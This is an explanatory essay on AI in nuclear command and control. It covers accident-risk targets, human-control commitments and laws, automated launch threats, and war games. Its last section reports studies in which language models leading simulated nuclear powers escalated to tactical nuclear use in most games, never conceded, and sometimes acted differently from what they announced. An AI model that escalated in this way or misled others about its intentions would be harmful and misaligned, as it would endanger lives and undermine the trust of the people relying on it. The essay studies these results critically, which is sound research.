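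Depp and Scharre's firmest proposal was that the United States should promise never to put nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Launching a ballistic missile is a decision to strike, but a nuclear-armed drone could go on patrol before anyone had made that decision, either as a signal or to get closer to a target. Control would then depend on its communications link and onboard software. American operators have lost such links before. A stealth drone ended up in Iranian hands in 2011, and in 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver. The new B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew. The general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said in 2016 that the B-21 would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but this was not official policy. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could in principle go on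 patrol in the way Depp and Scharre feared.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) doubted that any rule about human involvement would be enough. AI systems can produce false information that sounds certain, hackers can corrupt them, and their errors can spread unnoticed through connected systems. Operators may trust AI too much, or distrust it so completely that they hesitate when speed matters. All of these problems remain when a person makes the final decision.

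Saltini and Pan wanted governments to borrow a method from civil nuclear power. American regulators once told companies which safety features a reactor had to have. After a 1975 study of reactor accidents, and more so after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they began to estimate how likely each accident was. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. This kind of regulation sets the required result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. The commission illustrates it with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatically. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggested a limit such as one accidental launch in 10 million years, whatever the mix of people, AI and older equipment.

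Analysts would check a design against the limit with an event tree, a diagram that starts from one fault and branches at every safeguard. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins when an AI hallucinates threat data, but give no probabilities. With invented ones, it might work like this:

| Step | Attentive operators | Operators with automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a false threat | 1 in 10 per year | 1 in 10 per year |
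| Redundant systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders order a launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 2 million per year |

Both designs have a human in the loop, but the second exceeds the limit fivefold. The analysts would then have to add the results for every other fault that could start such a chain.

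The method's great merit is treating human control as something that can be strong or weak. Its weakness is that the probabilities it needs are difficult to estimate. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves many times, but nobody can observe how often presidents act on false warnings. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify and that states may find the exercise infeasible. They think it would still be worth trying, because even a failed attempt would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. A tree that starts from false data would also miss most of Johnson's war, in which the military signals were real and people misjudged them.

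Saltini and Pan prefer safety goals partly because rules about software are hard to verify. But a foreign government's secret estimate of its own accident risk would be no easier to check. Such estimates look more useful inside one government, where they could show which of two designs is safer even if both figures are wrong.

### False confidence and the case for forecasting models

Jack Shanahan, the general who rejected an American dead hand in 2019, returned to the subject after retiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) called the ban on AI launch decisions relatively easy to write and saw "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders as the harder problem. An image-recognition program may label vehicles for a conventional mission, and a language model may help draft an intelligence assessment. Their output can then inform nuclear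 advice without anyone in the nuclear chain knowing that AI shaped it. Shanahan wanted analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and the military to map how its conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions.

Johnson's remedy of separation would be hard to apply here, since presidents need to know about the conventional war. And the Pentagon is putting its AI in conventional systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June update to their earlier essay, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

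Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, quoted Shanahan's warning but still argued for wider use of AI. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to model how Chinese leaders would react to American strikes, based on profiles of individual leaders, their presumed aims and the forces on each side. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Under his proposal, commanders would treat the forecast as one input, and people would make every decision.

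Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. The reasoning is fair, but the condition is hard to establish. Forecasters are judged on many questions whose answers become known, and no nuclear-armed state has ever answered a conventional attack with a nuclear one. A model might have an excellent record on smaller clashes, but that wouldn't show whether the chance of a strike on Guam was 1 per cent or 30. Lin considers AI better suited to tasks with a clear right answer than to judging intent. Human advisers have no better evidence, and planners will have to guess at Chinese reactions with or without a model. The added risk of using one is that a president may mistake its estimate of "10 per cent" for a measurement. Peters would also let commanders ask the model which nuclear strike was most likely to end a war, which is much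 the same job that SPRS does.

### Promises and laws

The American commitment to a human in the loop began as a minor drafting point. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, former White House official Chris McGuire recalled that Pentagon staff found the idea "weird" when he suggested it in 2021. He said it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the staff had bigger things to worry about. McGuire never wanted to keep AI out of NC3 and expects it to be hugely beneficial for early warning, but he wants only people to make the first decision to use a nuclear weapon.

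Later commitments cover different parts of the process:

| Text | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through "human political control" | National policy |
| British, French and American paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint statement that does not mention AI |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, for a president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | National policy |
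| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements, not binding |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out a president's decision | Law that states a policy |
| US Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Proposed ban |

The 2022 American wording is the broadest, since it also covers warning and analysis, but it has not been widely adopted elsewhere. According to Shanahan, an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained a similar sentence, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. More than 40 other countries had endorsed that declaration by the end of 2023.

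Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed only on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, though he considered it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. AI Frontiers is less impressed, arguing that neither leader would ever have considered giving up that control. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on human control by October 2025. The states that had taken one had not fully specified which actions people must control.

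Lin doubts that governments could enforce anything stronger. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a cheating government could disguise that code. The treaty on automated nuclear systems that Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have proposed would face the same difficulty, while national law at least would not require inspecting a rival.

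In April 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have denied funds to any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Depp and Scharre saw an advantage in legislation because a later administration could not drop the requirement on its own. They also cited a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defences. The 2023 bill did not become law.

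Congress settled for less in section 1638. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, supports using AI in early warning networks. It also says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", among them the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from a campaign group that helped to develop the section, presents it as ensuring human control. AI Frontiers lists it among the laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. Both overstate it, since the section contains no ban, no limit on funding and no penalty. The section does go further than the earlier promises in one respect. Vaddi reads "positive human actions" as also requiring a person at each step after the president's decision,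 including a regional commander to whom a president had delegated a decision.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For autonomous weapons in general, the bill would require a way for people to intervene and records of how the system selected its targets, the kind of evidence that Johnson's investigators lacked. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

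The bill's general standard for weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from an existing Pentagon directive. Lin finds such phrases more reassuring than "in the loop" because they focus on what the person does. But they can also permit a lot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the directive allows a person to assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The nuclear ban is stricter, but it would still leave a gap that Depp and Scharre had identified. People could still send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol, although the drone would not be allowed to decide to detonate its warhead.

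According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate version was still the committee's text. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. The 2022 commitment remains in force. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that a Pentagon spokesperson had confirmed that the policy had not changed and that there was no plan to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

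## Automated threats and war games, 2023 to 2026

Lowther and McGiffin wanted an automated launch system so that no enemy would doubt American retaliation. A government could also use one to force concessions in a crisis. Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) examined that possibility using the work of Thomas Schelling, an American economist whose writing on bargaining shaped Cold War nuclear strategy.

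### Schelling's little black box

Suppose country A threatens a nuclear attack on country B, which also has nuclear weapons. B has good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would be close to suicide for A. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A cannot credibly promise to start a nuclear war, but it can raise the risk of one that neither side fully controls, and leave B to decide how much risk to bear.

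Schelling's extreme version of this idea was a "little black box" that launches automatically if B crosses a line. B can't hope that A's leader will back down, because the leader no longer has a choice. In an invented example, B would lose 1 unit by giving way and 20 units in a nuclear attack, so it should give way if it thinks the chance of attack is above 5 per cent. If B thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that A's leader would carry out the threat, it should resist. If A claims to have a machine that is certain to fire, B should give way even if it thinks the claim has only a 10 per cent chance of being true.

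The threat is believable because nobody can stop the box, but this also makes the box dangerous if it makes a mistake. Johnson feared that a third party might feed it false signals, or that a hacker might corrupt it. If the box has a 0.1 per cent chance of malfunctioning each day, it has about a 6 per cent chance of malfunctioning at least once in a 60-day crisis. That is more than the risk B refused to run, and A runs it too, because B would retaliate.

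The risk of a malfunction could exist whether or not B obeys, so it gives B a reason to obey only if A would then switch the box off. That might work if A is demanding that B withdraw from somewhere. If A only wants B to stay out of a war, the box may stay on until the war ends. B should then compare the chance of attack if it crosses the line with the chance if it does not.

Johnson added two complications from psychology. People often retaliate for revenge even when they have nothing to gain, so a human threat may already be more believable than Schelling's logic implies. And a leader who backs down before a machine may lose less face than one who backs down before a rival, because the confrontation is less a test of wills. Johnson also expected leaders to underestimate the danger of accidents, since they tend to overestimate both their control of events and their enemies' discipline. He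 concluded that the risks of such brinkmanship outweighed any likely bargaining benefit, but conceded that his case, like Schelling's, was mostly deductive.

### The Estonia experiment

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe their survey of over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. They asked respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. In one version, Vladimir Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the intervention.

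Automating the threat made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would carry it out. It made MPs nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe three experiments in *Out of the Loop*, a draft of the study they later published in the journal International Organization as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). The participants were 800 citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 MPs in October 2024. Everyone first read an ambiguous version of the threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention a nuclear response. Each citizen then read one of the two nuclear threats, chosen at random, with about 400 people in each group in the first survey. There were too few MPs to divide, so each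 read both threats in random order.

In the first survey, automation raised by 12.3 points the average estimate of how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon. The share who "strongly opposed" crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Because a real system might have an override, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped from the second survey a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The essay's figure of 13 points may come from this second survey, the only one with over 1,000 people.

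The MPs' average answers were:

| Question | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Willingness to back down, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The nine-point effect comes from reducing the seven-point scale to a simple measure of support for crossing the line. Its p-value is about 0.01, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of very roughly 2 to 16 points. Automation probably influenced some MPs, but the experiment was too small to show how many.

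It is harder to say why the automated threat moved the MPs. They estimated that crossing the line added about 12 percentage points to the chance of nuclear use when Putin was in charge and about 11 when the computer was, so automation gave them no extra reason to obey. The same was true of the public in the first survey. Their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch rose by over 13 points, slightly more than their estimate for a deliberate one. People thought the machine made nuclear war more likely whatever NATO did, but Schelling's argument depends on it increasing the risk added by crossing the line.

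Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the computer, which nobody can bargain with, and some may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, though the second fits Johnson's point about losing face.

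### Bluffing and the proposed remedies

A real government would also have to convince others that its automated system was switched on. The survey avoided this problem by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that it was. If an automated threat works, a government has a reason to pretend to have the system, since pretending avoids the risk of a malfunction. A government that did have the system could hardly prove it by publishing the code, because an enemy might find a weakness there.

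Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the problem but think some claims would still be believable, such as those from a government losing a war or an autocrat known to distrust the army. Spies might find out whether a claim is true, and a leader caught bluffing would be believed less later. They also argue that a rival need not be certain the claim is true, as in the invented example above. Still, an unconfirmed threat would probably have swayed fewer people than the one in the survey, which failed to sway many respondents.

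They propose that governments announce in advance that they would impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state found to be building an automated launch system. They want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat in war games, but not to automate its own launch decisions. They also recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, which would reduce the fear of decapitation that led Soviet leaders to build Perimeter. But that remedy suits defensive automation better than the Estonia scenario, in which Russia uses an automated launch system to keep territory it has conquered.

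Their last proposal is a binding treaty against automated launch, which each signatory would also write into its own law. It would go further than the Biden-Xi statement and could include Russia. They admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. That problem matters less for a system meant to coerce than for a secret dead hand, because a state can frighten a rival with automated launch only by announcing it, and the announcement would itself break the treaty. However, a government that had just invaded Estonia might not care much about breaking a treaty.

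### Which governments would take the risk

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in the Texas National Security Review, Horowitz (2026) argues that the risks a state accepts will depend heavily on what it believes about its weapons and the technology. A government confident in its second-strike forces has little to gain from unreliable software that saves a few minutes, but one that fears losing its forces may take the chance. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats may also be tempted because automation would reduce their dependence on officers who might disobey. By the same reasoning, the governments most attracted to automated launch would be the least willing to sign a treaty against it.

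In Horowitz's model, beliefs about the technology pass through three stages. At first people expect too much of a new system, and automation bias is at its worst. After disappointments they may trust it too little, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating ones were available. Finally, with experience, people's expectations come to match the system's performance. Too little trust is also dangerous, since officers may ignore software that could expose a false warning. But Horowitz thinks a little excess distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it keeps operators checking.

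The third stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. Pilots learn the limits of an autopilot over thousands of flights, but an officer may spend a whole career without seeing a real attack or a serious false alarm. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether AI will make nuclear relations more or less stable.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) offers some evidence on what people do when they doubt their control over their own weapons. It describes a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong rival over a territory called Gray Region, first in a mild crisis and then in a more severe one. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a way to hack the rival's NC3, one learned that its own NC3 had a weakness, one had both conditions,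 and a control group had neither. The researchers recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, attacked the rival's nuclear forces, or gave junior commanders or machines some control over launch.

Schneider and colleagues found that a weakness in NC3 created no immediate incentive to fire first, although many theorists had expected it to push a state to fire before it lost the ability to do so. Teams that could hack their rival behaved most dangerously, because the advantage made them overconfident and more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 29 teams, so those percentages represent only about three to six teams.

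Teams with a weakness in their own NC3 were more inclined to let junior commanders launch or to rely on automation. They believed this solved their problem, but it also increased the danger of an accidental launch. The Soviet Union made the same trade-off with Perimeter. The teams' choices support Horowitz's claim that insecure states will accept more risk from automation.

The game tested cyber vulnerabilities, not AI. Players could choose automation, but the researchers did not vary how intelligent or reliable it was. The results therefore help predict when leaders might hand over a launch decision, but not whether they would trust an AI system's advice.

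### War games without people

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google). Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The action could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and an "accident" sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

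Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high because it counts every choice at or above a limited strike on the list of options, including two threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents reduced their aggression after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

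Payne mentions two earlier studies from 2024 that Schneider worked on. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in those studies are long out of date, and newer ones have also replaced the models Payne tested.

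The strongest objection in War on the Rocks to war games between language models came in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), by Panda and Reddie, two researchers who run war games with people. They argue that a war game exists to study human judgement under pressure: what players notice, how a team argues, and how they explain themselves afterwards. In their view, games between models show how models behave but reveal little about a crisis between human leaders. Panda and Reddie would use language models to write scenarios, suggest enemy moves to human players and sort through transcripts.

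They are right about human leaders. Payne's 95 per cent and Schneider's 11 to 21 per cent, for example, are not evidence that machines are several times more warlike, because the games differed in scenario, rules and length. The objection also counts against Robert Peters's plan to forecast Chinese reactions with AI. But the models' behaviour still matters if officers consult them when planning operations.

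Panda and Reddie think the models escalated because of their training data. The best-known works of nuclear strategy concern threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie present this as a plausible explanation but don't test it.

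Payne's results only partly fit this explanation. The three models presumably learned from many of the same strategic texts, yet they behaved very differently. With the same training, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gave way when it faced certain defeat. Panda and Reddie reverse this hypothesis, describing it as an explanation of why such training makes models escalate.

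The design of the games offers a simpler explanation. Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would drive away allies, and in another that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The deadlines came with the most threatening scenarios, so the scenarios may partly explain even GPT-5.2's change of behaviour, as Payne acknowledges.

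Payne answers that the models would have behaved more alike if the framing had driven their behaviour. Their differences show that the framing was not the only cause, but the framing could still have made all three more aggressive. Researchers could test this by rerunning the games with neutral instructions and a score that penalises nuclear use. If the models still made no concessions, there would be a much stronger case that their training was to blame. Researchers could then give one model extra training on how wars end and see whether it then backed down.
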